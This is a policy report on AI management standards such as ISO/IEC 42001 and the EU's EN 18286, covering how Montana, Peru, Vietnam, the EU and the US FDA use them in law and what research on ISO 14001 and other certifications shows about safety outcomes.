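Texas still has a similar defence in its AI law, which took effect in January 2026. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review can defend itself if it substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework. The law doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, but a company could reasonably argue that the standard qualifies.

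### Montana and Peru put the standard in law

A law can name a standard and still require very little of companies. As introduced in January 2025, Montana's Right to Compute Act required private operators to be able to shut down any AI that controlled critical infrastructure and return the infrastructure to human control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)*. They also needed a risk management policy with a fallback mechanism. The shutdown rule was a substantive safety requirement because an inspector could have tested it by asking a power company to switch off the AI.

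An amendment to the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) replaced a shutdown requirement with a duty to write a risk management policy after deploying a critical AI system. The policy must be reasonable and must "consider" the NIST framework, an ISO standard or another recognised framework. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as a softening of the rules. The final text, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), refers to "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for 42001 carried over from the amendment.

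Under Montana's act, a power company can read ISO/IEC 42001, reject most of it and still comply, provided its policy is reasonable. It can also write the policy after the AI is running the equipment, although the standard calls for companies to check that a system meets its requirements before deployment. The act's opening recitals refer to economic growth, national security and American technological leadership. The act refers to a management standard instead of setting a safety rule, and trade law played no part in that.

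Peru's rule is much stronger. Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025), a decree from the prime minister's office, obliges public bodies to use the Peruvian edition of ISO/IEC 42001 when they develop AI systems. The decree came into force on 22 January 2026, according to Osterling (2026), a law firm. PROMPERÚ, the government's export and tourism agency, published the timetable for public bodies:

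| Public bodies | Deadline |
|---|---|
| National government, Congress, courts and autonomous constitutional bodies | 9 September 2026 |
| Regional governments, public universities, state-owned companies and the public health insurer | 9 September 2027 |
| Larger municipalities | 9 September 2028 |

Smaller municipalities may choose whether to take part.

Public bodies must use the standard but do not need a certificate. The duty applies when they develop AI, so a public hospital that buys finished triage software could argue that it is exempt. The decree requires private companies to have clear policies on matters such as security and transparency, with international technical standards as a reference, but it only promotes ISO/IEC 42001 to them. The digital government secretariat can report officials who fail to comply to the national audit office. A bill published by Peru's Congress would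 make breaches of the AI rules punishable under the laws that govern each sector.

The decree contains safety rules of its own, which matter more for how AI systems behave. It forbids certain uses, such as predicting from people's profiles whether they will commit crimes. It also classifies software that sets priorities among emergency patients as high-risk. A public hospital that develops a triage model must assess the model's impact beforehand, audit it for vulnerabilities and bias before and during use, and make sure that trained staff can stop or overrule it. A private hospital also needs staff who can overrule the model, but its impact assessment is voluntary. The decree sets no limit on how many urgent patients the model may miss.

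The recitals of Peru's decree mention digital transformation, human rights, and economic and social development, but do not cite trade rules to justify the duty. Past practice is a better explanation, since a 2007 resolution had already obliged public bodies to use the Peruvian edition of an ISO standard on information security. The 2025 decree repealed that resolution and required them to use the current editions of two other standards, on information security controls and on risk management. After 18 years of this practice, adding an AI standard was a small step. *AI laws and regulation in Peru*, a guide by the law firm CMS, concludes that Peru "nationalises" ISO standards and makes them enforceable in public purchasing or compliance requirements. This slightly overstates the effect on private companies, because adoption by the standards institute does not bind them.

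The decree names the 2025 Peruvian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, so the legal duty based on it stays the same until the government changes it, even if ISO revises the standard. For the information security and risk standards, the decree refers to whichever edition is current. Those duties change as soon as Peru's standards institute replaces its edition, so a standards committee can change what the law requires without a vote in Congress or a new decree.

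### Compulsory certification

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 March 2026. Suppliers must put high-risk AI systems through a conformity assessment before use and again after significant changes, according to Digital Policy Alert. Some systems must be certified. Foreign suppliers of systems that need certification must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in Vietnam, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* explains. Systems already in operation have 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field, according to LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025).

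An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not by itself satisfy Vietnam's law, which calls for an assessment of the AI system. The certificate might count as supporting evidence that the supplier manages risks well, but how much it counts depends on detailed rules. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), lawyers in Vietnam, wrote in February that the points the government still had to clarify included the assessment procedures and the criteria for classifying risk.

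The law's state policies, as printed by Viet Nam News, include international integration and helping to shape global standards, but also national interests and sovereignty. Listing these policies does not amount to claiming that WTO rules oblige Vietnam to follow ISO standards. Foreign suppliers tend to complain about rules like the law's requirement for a local presence.

Some authorities require an independent check without using an ISO standard. New York City forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year, as Faveri and colleagues note. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and the employer publishes a summary. The city does not limit how much these rates may differ between groups.

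### How ISO 13485 became American safety law

Medical devices provide a precedent for making a management standard compulsory. ISO 13485, a quality management standard based on ISO 9001, covers how companies design, make and monitor medical devices. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no maximum failure rate for products. Since 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required device makers to run a quality system that meets the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 and some additional US requirements, such as those on records and labelling.

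The FDA does not require a certificate, and a company that has one must still admit the agency's inspectors. Since 2003, Canada has required manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices to hold a certificate.

Trade had some influence on the American decision. The FDA wanted its rules to match those of other regulators, and it estimated that companies would save more than $500 million a year, largely because they would no longer have to satisfy two sets of requirements. The TBT Agreement's negotiators had this benefit in mind, but the treaty did not force a quick change. ISO published the first edition of ISO 13485 in 1996, a year after the agreement took effect, and the FDA kept its own text for another 30 years. The agency's earlier rules resembled ISO 9001, so they may already have satisfied the treaty.

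The standard works as safety law because other rules cover the devices themselves. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most low-risk devices, such as bandages, can go on sale without review. Makers of medium-risk devices usually have to show that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Makers of the highest-risk devices, such as heart valves, need strong evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials. Once devices are on sale, companies must report deaths and serious injuries linked to them, and the FDA can order recalls.

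In 2018 the FDA authorised ContaCT, AI software that looks for blocked arteries in scans of possible stroke patients and alerts a specialist. In a study of about 300 scans, it caught about 88% of the blockages and correctly raised no alert for about 90% of the other scans. The goal was to show that each figure was above 80%. That would permit a miss rate close to 20%, but a radiologist still reads every scan in the usual order, so a patient whom the software misses gets the same care as before. The FDA then set rules for this type of software, including performance testing. Another company could fully comply with ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, and still be unable to sell a similar product because the product failed its tests.

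AI laws outside the EU have only some equivalents.

| Rules around the quality system | American medical devices | AI laws outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the product before sale | FDA review of most medium-risk and high-risk devices | Vietnam requires an assessment of high-risk systems |
| Evidence of performance | Test results, judged for each type of device | New York City requires bias figures, without a limit |
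| Response to harmful products | Injury reports, inspections and recalls | Peru's secretariat can ask for information, issue alerts and refer cases to other authorities |

The main difference between product rules and a general AI law is scope. The FDA can set rules for stroke software because it knows what the product is for and which mistakes matter. A general AI law covers hiring tools, chatbots and power grids at once, so lawmakers tend to rely on procedures that suit all of them. They sometimes leave out products that already have a regulator. Colorado's new law, for example, does not apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees.

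A country that made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory without adding rules for particular products would copy the part of American medical device law that does least to keep bad products off the market.

### Contracts and insurance

Buyers can make the standard binding by contract, without new legislation or regulation. If a hospital's contract requires its software supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a supplier that loses it breaches the contract. The hospital can then end the contract or claim damages, depending on the terms, which courts will enforce. The duty binds only the supplier that signed, but that supplier may require the same of the companies it relies on. Microsoft, for example, accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as one way for its AI system suppliers to show that they meet its requirements.

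The TBT Agreement binds governments, so a private hospital can demand any certificate without notifying anyone or explaining why it chose ISO's text. Commercial pressure like this helped ISO 9001 spread through supply chains, but demand for AI standards is less developed. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that adoption of formal AI standards "remains the exception rather than the rule", partly because industry produces unofficial frameworks faster. A supplier whose customers ask for four frameworks may reasonably wait to see which one becomes most widely used.

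A contract can also go beyond the standard. The hospital could require the software to miss no more than 5% of urgent patients, test it on last year's records and refuse to pay if it fails. The hospital could introduce this substantive safety requirement long before a legislature agreed on a limit. But many hospitals lack the bargaining power to insist on this and, like a small health ministry, may settle for a certificate.

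Insurers can put similar pressure on companies by charging more or refusing cover when they don't like how a company manages AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business whose insurer adopts them may have no cover for some of the harm its AI causes, which gives it a reason to look for a specialist policy and accept its conditions.

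Whether those conditions include ISO/IEC 42001 certification depends on how well the certificate predicts claims. Suppose both hospitals in the earlier example are certified, though one misses 100 urgent patients a year and the other 1,000. If 1 in 100 missed patients leads to a $500,000 payment, the first hospital costs its insurer about $500,000 a year and the second about $5 million. An insurer that charged both the same price because of the certificate would lose money on the second or drive the first away, so it would do better to ask for the miss rate.

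Some specialist insurers already assess the AI system itself. Armilla AI, a Canadian company, assesses a model before arranging cover, and its policy can pay out if the model later performs much worse than it did in that assessment. A model that always missed 20% of urgent patients might therefore never trigger a payment. But the insurer knows the miss rate when it sets the price, so a hospital with a poor model can expect to pay more.

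## Why the European Union wrote its own AI quality standard

The EU's AI Act relies on standards more heavily than most AI laws, and it gives a legal advantage to companies that follow certain ones. The European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in March 2026, but the first standard to carry that advantage was EN 18286, a quality management standard that a European committee wrote for the Act.

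### How a standard gains legal effect in the EU

Since 1985, EU product laws have normally stated the results a product must achieve and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk AI, a category that includes software for triaging emergency patients and for ranking job applicants. Articles 9 to 15 set the "essential requirements" for these systems, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to run a quality management system. It lists 13 elements that this must include, from a strategy for complying with the law to procedures for reporting serious incidents.

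The Commission starts the process by asking the European standards bodies for standards on particular subjects. It sent CEN and CENELEC a first request on AI while the Act was still a draft. They gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one that matched the final Act. The new request listed ten subjects. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, although CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024.

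Experts on the committee, JTC 21, write the text. European Commission officials attend as observers and do not draft or vote. Seven officials had registered with the committee, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

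| Date | Step for EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | First Commission request |
| June 2025 | Second request, matching the final Act |
| October 2025 | Draft ready for public enquiry, when anyone can comment |
| 11 June 2026 | Approval vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation in the Official Journal takes effect |

The vote date comes from the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the adoption and citation dates come from Digital Policy Alert. The Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

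Before it cites a standard, the Commission checks whether the text covers the legal requirements it is meant to. It also checks whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could repeat the tests. After citation, providers who follow the standard get the presumption of conformity, although an authority can still prove that a particular provider breaks the law. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

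### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

The request allowed JTC 21 to base its standards fully or partly on ISO and IEC texts, but only if they were compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and requirements, and with the EU's "values and principles". The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 and concluded that it was unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" in what the two texts mean by risk and in the purpose of their management systems. Its reply to the Ombudsman does not elaborate, but the two texts show what it meant.

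ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can include a lawsuit, a lost customer or a late product launch. The EU AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and its requirements address harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a company that makes triage software could halve the number of urgent patients it misses by buying better training data for €3 million. If it does nothing, it expects to pay €1 million in claims. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to consider the consequences for patients, but the company sets its own criteria for whether those consequences justify the expense. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to first eliminate or reduce such risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. The provider may rely on other measures, such as warnings and user training,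 only after that. Buying the data is feasible, so the company would find it hard to justify not buying it on grounds of cost.

The management systems also have different purposes. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of EN 18286 released for comment, defines "quality" as meeting legal requirements. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, where quality also covers customer expectations. An organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own objectives and scope, whereas Article 17 applies to every high-risk system that a provider puts on the EU market. In a brief on the Act, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, argued that the standards should address risks to people and focus on AI systems rather than organisations.

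ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of how AI affects individuals and society, and it commits organisations to meeting their legal obligations. A conscientious provider could therefore build the whole of Article 17 into an ISO/IEC 42001 system. But if the Commission had cited the standard, a less conscientious provider could have set lenient criteria, followed them, and still been legally presumed to meet Article 17.

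The Commission has no general objection to ISO management standards. In January 2022 it cited the European edition of ISO 13485 under the EU's medical device law, together with a European amendment that shows which legal requirements each clause covers. ISO 13485 was easier to use because it was written for regulation, and its title includes the words "requirements for regulatory purposes". The title of EN 18286 uses almost the same words, with "EU AI Act" added.

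### The two standards compared

Annex D of the draft matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. The clauses on management responsibility, planning, support and performance evaluation all have counterparts. The annex leaves two entries blank, for the strategy for complying with the law and for "Operation and control", which covers what happens once a system is in use. The blank entries exaggerate the difference between the two documents, because the annex compares only the main clauses, and some of the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 also deal with systems in use.

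| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft EN 18286, with the Act's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The organisation assesses risks to itself, individuals and society against its own criteria | The provider controls risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, through a system that satisfies Article 9 |
| Testing | The organisation defines its tests and its criteria for release | The provider tests before, during and after development, with a separate standard for testing accuracy |
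| Data | Data must meet requirements that the organisation sets | The provider has procedures for every step from acquiring data to retaining it, and two other standards supply the detail |
| Monitoring | The organisation decides what to measure and when | The provider collects evidence on how each system performs after sale, as Article 72 requires |
| Serious incidents | The organisation plans how to inform users | The provider reports to the authorities within legal deadlines |

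The two standards are fairly similar on testing and data, because both leave the provider to write most of the procedures. The main difference is that EN 18286 requires a provider to connect its tests to legal requirements. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an article by the law firm CMS, also lists rules for changes to a system, including changes the provider plans in advance for software that keeps learning after sale.

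The difference is largest for serious incidents. Suppose triage software sends a patient to the back of the queue and the patient dies. As the example of the two hospitals showed, this need not be a failure under ISO/IEC 42001 if the mistake falls within the error rate the organisation accepted. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, with no exception for errors the provider expected. The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 days if somebody has died. If the software is also a medical device, the manufacturer reports the death under the device rules instead. Reporting does not limit how many patients a model may miss, but it lets somebody outside the company learn of the consequences.

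### EN 18286 is also a process standard

EN 18286 mostly covers policies, roles, procedures, records and reviews, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the standard, says it "changes everything", which seems overstated. Providers set their own quality objectives, which should be verifiable and take account of the law, but the clauses on objectives and reviews contain no error rate or pass mark.

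Under the Commission's checklist, a harmonised standard should set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. A standard that supports Article 17 can hardly meet this test, because Article 17 imposes a duty on companies.

A table in Annex ZA shows which parts of the Act the standard covers, and therefore where the presumption of conformity applies. In the draft, the table lists all 13 elements of Article 17, Article 72's duty to monitor systems after sale, and the first sentence of Article 11, on technical documentation. The standard covers the element on risk management only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9. It does not cover Article 17(2), which lets providers apply quality management in proportion to their size. The table also omits the essential requirements in Articles 9, 10 and 12 to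 15.

A company that fully follows EN 18286 therefore gets no presumption that its triage software is accurate enough. Like a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001, it could sell a model that misses 20% of urgent patients. But it would also have to show that the model meets Article 15, which requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". EN 18286 requires the company to document how it meets each essential requirement and, where it uses its own methods instead of a cited standard, to justify them and supply objective evidence. An inspector who thinks 20% is too high could read the company's file and cite Article 15, though the article doesn't set a number.

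### Which pending standards could set limits

The draft's Annex B lists the standards that should cover the rest.

| Draft standard | Subject | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284, supported by prEN 18283 | Quality of datasets, and bias | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
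| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

The standard on accuracy and robustness is the most likely to contain something like a limit on missed patients. Under the Commission's request, the standard must make providers "select, declare, and reliably measure" the accuracy of their systems, so in most cases the provider will choose and publish both the measure and the level. The request also asks for measures and levels for specific AI systems "where justified". JTC 21 is therefore allowed, but not clearly required, to set a 5% limit for triage software.

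Even a rule about declaring accuracy would help buyers if it made companies use a suitable measure. The request warns against confusing accuracy with "statistical accuracy", the share of all cases that a system gets right. In the earlier two-hospital example, the safer model raises so many false alarms that it is right in only 40,900 of 50,000 cases, or about 82%. The model that misses ten times as many urgent patients is right in 48,000, or 96%, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the more dangerous model as 96% accurate. If the standard made every manufacturer of triage software declare the share of urgent patients its software misses, the hospital would see 2% for the safer model and 20% for the other.

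The dataset standards could also contain measurable requirements. Article 10 requires training data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. A standard could require, for example, comparing the ages of patients in the data with those of patients in the hospital's area. Agreeing on how large a difference is acceptable would be harder, and the answer probably varies by use.

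The risk management standard seems the least likely to set limits, because it has to suit every kind of high-risk system. Human oversight is easier to check, since an inspector can see whether a nurse is able to overrule the software. A rule that the nurse must be able to do so would be a substantive safety requirement even without a numerical limit.

### The standards were late

The Act's duties for the listed high-risk uses, including emergency triage, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws were due a year later. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by asking a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They also planned to skip the final vote on a standard if the public enquiry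 went well and to leave comments for the next edition. They aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, which was after the August 2026 deadline.

The European Union then changed the deadlines through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment's recitals mention delays in preparing standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, now gives 2028 as the year when the Act is expected to take full effect.

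Without the amendment, triage companies would have had to comply with Article 17 for ten weeks before the Commission cited EN 18286. They could have done so by other means, but without the presumption of conformity.

The delay would probably have been necessary even if the European Union had used ISO/IEC 42001, which had been available since December 2023. Citing it would have provided a standard for Article 17 more than two years earlier, but companies would still have had no harmonised standards for risk management, data or accuracy. Those subjects are harder, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not settle them.

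### The cost to exporters

A software company in Brazil or Japan with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate now has a second standard to consider if it sells high-risk AI in the EU. Trade negotiators wanted common standards to prevent this duplication, which would get worse if China, India and the United States also wrote quality standards for their own AI laws.

The Commission and the standards bodies have reasonable answers to part of this complaint. EN 18286 is voluntary, and European companies face the same choice as foreign ones. The draft does not require a separate quality management system, so the Brazilian company can add the missing parts to the system it has. It can start with Annex D, and it will recognize the clauses on policy and objectives, which JTC 21 adapted from ISO/IEC 42001. Most providers of the listed high-risk systems may also assess their own conformity without paying an outside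 auditor, unless another law, such as the one on medical devices, requires one.

These answers reduce the work but do not remove it. The company still has to write a strategy for complying with EU law, set up reporting to European authorities and document its evidence for each essential requirement. But the Act would require most of that work even if EN 18286 didn't exist. The standard itself adds the work of learning a second text and keeping up with its revisions.

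### Private committees and fundamental rights

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, raised a different objection in a July 2025 complaint to the European Ombudsman. It said that private bodies were writing rules that have legal force and affect fundamental rights, without enough transparency, and that a few large companies dominated the work.

The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in a dispute over defective building stone in Ireland, the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the work on them in detail. In 2024 it held that the public interest justified public access to such standards. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the public should also know who writes them. It had asked the Commission who employed JTC 21's experts, but the Commission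 did not have that information. Under the code of conduct of CEN and CENELEC, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

The Commission replied that the drafts and minutes are not yet law, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. It pointed to its own review, the public enquiry and the right of member states and the Parliament to object. It also defended industry's role on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. As evidence of balance, it cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The EU also gives four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups a total of about €4.2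 million a year for work on standards of all kinds. The small business organisation leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The consumer organisation, ANEC, contributed to the text from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant whose clients are technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for information about those clients. The number of experts is also a poor guide to votes, because national standards bodies approve the final text. The argument about technical knowledge applies to deciding how software should log events, but engineers have no special authority on how much discrimination is acceptable.

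The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission subjects the standards to meaningful review, but she also suggested ways to get the standards bodies to work more openly (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The rules on openness could change, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the one that governs European standardisation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

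The draft of EN 18286 leaves each provider to decide what risk to people's rights is acceptable. An annex recommends consulting the people affected, including on the criteria for acceptable risk, but it is only guidance. If JTC 21 set a maximum difference between ethnic groups in the share of urgent patients missed, a private committee would be deciding a question of equality. Without such a limit, that decision falls to the company that sells the software, at least until an authority or a court intervenes.

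The Commission could set the limit itself through the common specifications that Article 41 of the Act allows. These would be easier to defend as public decisions. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any and would reconsider only if the standards proved inadequate.

### What the EU took from ISO and what it changed

The EU had good reasons to use ISO/IEC 42001. The text was finished, many European experts knew it, and the Commission was under severe time pressure. In its request, the Commission had expressed full support for international cooperation on standards. WTO law also favours international standards, but it allows a government to depart from one that does not suit its aim. The Commission said, in effect, that ISO/IEC 42001 did not suit its aim.

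International texts still heavily influenced the European standard. Many of the definitions in the draft of EN 18286 come from ISO, and its requirement for records of nonconformities is identical to the one in ISO/IEC 42001. JTC 21 is also working with ISO and IEC standards on logging and on evaluating software that processes language. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith calls the quality standard "home-grown", in contrast to the logging standard, which carries an ISO/IEC number. The EU seems readiest to take international texts for definitions, management routines and methods of measurement, where agreement requires little compromise. It insisted on its own text to define whose risks count and which duties a company has to meet.

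Writing its own standard took the EU more than three years from the first request to the first citation. It also required a standing committee, Commission staff who could review technical drafts, and public money for the groups that took part. The EU could count on foreign companies to follow its standard because they want to sell in its market. A small country has few of these advantages, so its officials may reasonably choose ISO/IEC 42001 even if they share the Commission's doubts about it.

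CEN's rules require its members outside the EU, including the standards bodies of Britain, Serbia and Türkiye, to publish EN 18286 as well. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition on 23 July 2026, although the AI Act is not British law. Officials in these countries who want to refer to a national standard on managing AI may soon be able to choose between the international text and one written for EU law.

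## Whether management certification makes AI safer

An official choosing between ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 would want to know whether companies that follow such standards cause less harm. Companies first earned ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in 2024, so most of the evidence comes from older management standards for the environment, quality and information security. The most useful evidence is on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, partly because American law makes many factories report their toxic waste whether or not they are certified.

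### Why simple comparisons mislead

Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, so those that do may already differ from the rest. Suppose the hospitals that certify are those with careful managers, and their triage software already misses 5% of urgent patients, compared with 10% at other hospitals. Two years later, the figures are 4% and 8%. The certified hospitals still miss urgent patients at half the rate, but their rate fell by one percentage point while the others' fell by two. Comparing only the later figures would lead someone to credit the certificate with a gap that existed before it.

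This problem, called self-selection, can also hide a benefit. If hospitals with bad records sought certificates to reassure patients, certified hospitals might look worse than the rest even though certification had helped them.

Researchers try to correct for self-selection by comparing each certified company with its own past or with similar companies that did not certify, or by modelling the decision to certify. None of the studies below randomly assigned companies to certify, which would be the cleanest test.

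### ISO 14001 and pollution

*The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) followed 7,899 American factories from 1995 to 2001. The researchers weighted each factory's toxic waste by how poisonous it was and compared it with the amount expected for a factory of that size and industry. They measured having an environmental management system separately from holding a certificate for one. Factories had to tell the government what had prompted changes that reduced their waste. If a factory credited internal pollution audits or a formal scheme for staff suggestions, for example, the researchers counted it as having a working system.

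To deal with self-selection, King and colleagues compared each factory with its own earlier record and allowed for changes that affected all factories in a given year. Factories with a management system improved more in the following year. Certification itself had no significant link with improvement, although they warn that few factories had held certificates for long. Certified factories also tended to produce more toxic waste than their peers.

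Customers seem to explain this pattern. Factories were more likely to get certified when their buyers were far away or abroad and could not easily see how the factories were run. Ford, General Motors and Toyota had said they would prefer certified suppliers. Factories that sold to car makers were more likely to be certified, but the researchers found no sign that they were more likely to have a working management system.

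The most favourable result concerns compliance with the law. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, by Potoski and Prakash, studied 3,709 American factories that had to follow clean air rules, of which 151 held ISO 14001 certificates. Government records for 2000 and 2001 showed that certified factories were in breach of the rules 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Adjusting for factories' past records and for self-selection raised the estimated benefit to about 25 fewer days in breach a year.

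Most of that benefit therefore comes from the statistical model, which first predicts which factories would certify and then adjusts the comparison accordingly. The main version assumes that a factory's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to certify. The researchers defend this assumption by arguing that American clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, and seldom limit the amount of pollution. The result also held without the assumption, but then depended more on the mathematical form of the model.

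The certified factories that Potoski and Prakash studied had rules to obey and inspectors who could catch violations, so better management had a clear target. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if the law were weaker. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 in a country without AI rules has to set most of its own targets. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a separate study of more than 3,000 factories, found that certified factories also cut their pollution by more than uncertified ones.

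Later research has not settled the matter. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 studies, including the one by King and colleagues, that used measured environmental results instead of managers' opinions. Eight found an improvement linked to certification, six found no significant effect and two had mixed results. The studies' samples and methods vary widely, as the selection below shows.

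| Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 264 certified American factories | Before and after certification, with no uncertified factories | 75% reduced toxic emissions |
| 37 paper factories in Quebec | Monthly records over seven years | One of two water pollutants fell |
| 116 Swedish manufacturers | Changes at certified and uncertified firms | No significant difference |
| 76 Indian iron and steel firms | Each firm with itself over seven years | Lower carbon dioxide emissions |
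| 2,690 South Korean factories | Certified and uncertified, with a correction for self-selection | Less pollution, but more energy used for the same output |

The first row shows why a comparison group matters, since the certificate may have added nothing if uncertified factories cut their emissions too. The Swedish result is more informative because *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* covers 12 years and accounts for how much the 66 certified firms had been improving before they adopted the standard. The South Korean result shows that a standard can improve one outcome at the expense of another, because the certified factories had installed more pollution equipment, which uses energy.

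*Greener standards, cleaner production?* also reports a new analysis of 512 large companies between 2013 and 2022. It estimates that a company going from no certified sites to all certified sites would use about 16% less energy for the same output within a year. But the model also implies that the saving would eventually exceed 99%, which no manufacturer could achieve. The model calculates the long-run effect by dividing the first-year effect by a number close to zero, so small errors become enormous. In simpler models of the same companies, certification had no significant link with energy use, and the study describes its findings as associations rather than proof of cause.

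The wider literature could easily give readers too favorable a picture of certification. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, reviewed 94 papers on the environmental management standard. They found that 81% measured environmental effects by asking people for their views, most often environmental managers. Only 14% used databases of emissions or similar records, and only 17% dealt with the risk that respondents would give flattering answers. All 14 papers on legal compliance reported a benefit, but only 10 of 16 on air pollution and 2 of 6 on water pollution did.

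### Workplaces and information security

ISO 9001, the quality standard, has a good record on business results. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that had not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster and paid their staff more. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

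The researchers matched companies partly on their injury records from the previous two years, so a difference in past safety is unlikely to explain the result. But matching cannot remove differences that the data do not show. For example, a company that expects to grow may have the money and the motive to seek a certificate, and would probably have outlived its competitors anyway. Even if ISO 9001 did help companies succeed, their success does not show that customers received safer products.

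Some researchers have used share prices to judge whether certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is worthwhile. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) examined 76 certifications between 2001 and 2018 and found that the companies' shares did worse than the wider market would predict. Shares rose after 145 awards of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that requires a short list of basic technical protections. Other researchers studied 111 announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification and found that shares rose. Investors may be guessing at costs and sales, so these results provide little evidence of whether certification kept hackers out.

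Better evidence on break-ins comes from studying security protections themselves. Firms often spend more on security after an attack, which can make spending look harmful. To avoid this problem, economists who surveyed Israeli firms used the firms' answers about a government cybersecurity directive to isolate differences in protection that attacks had not caused. They found that firms with more protections were less likely to suffer a breach. Certification should help if it leads firms to install such protections, but the survey did not test whether it does.

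### Certificates without changed practice

One explanation for the uneven results is that companies can earn the same certificate with very different levels of effort. Among 72 American factories in one of the studies that found no overall effect, those that had implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly polluted less than uncertified factories. Those that had implemented it superficially did no better than uncertified ones, so the benefit did not show up in the average.

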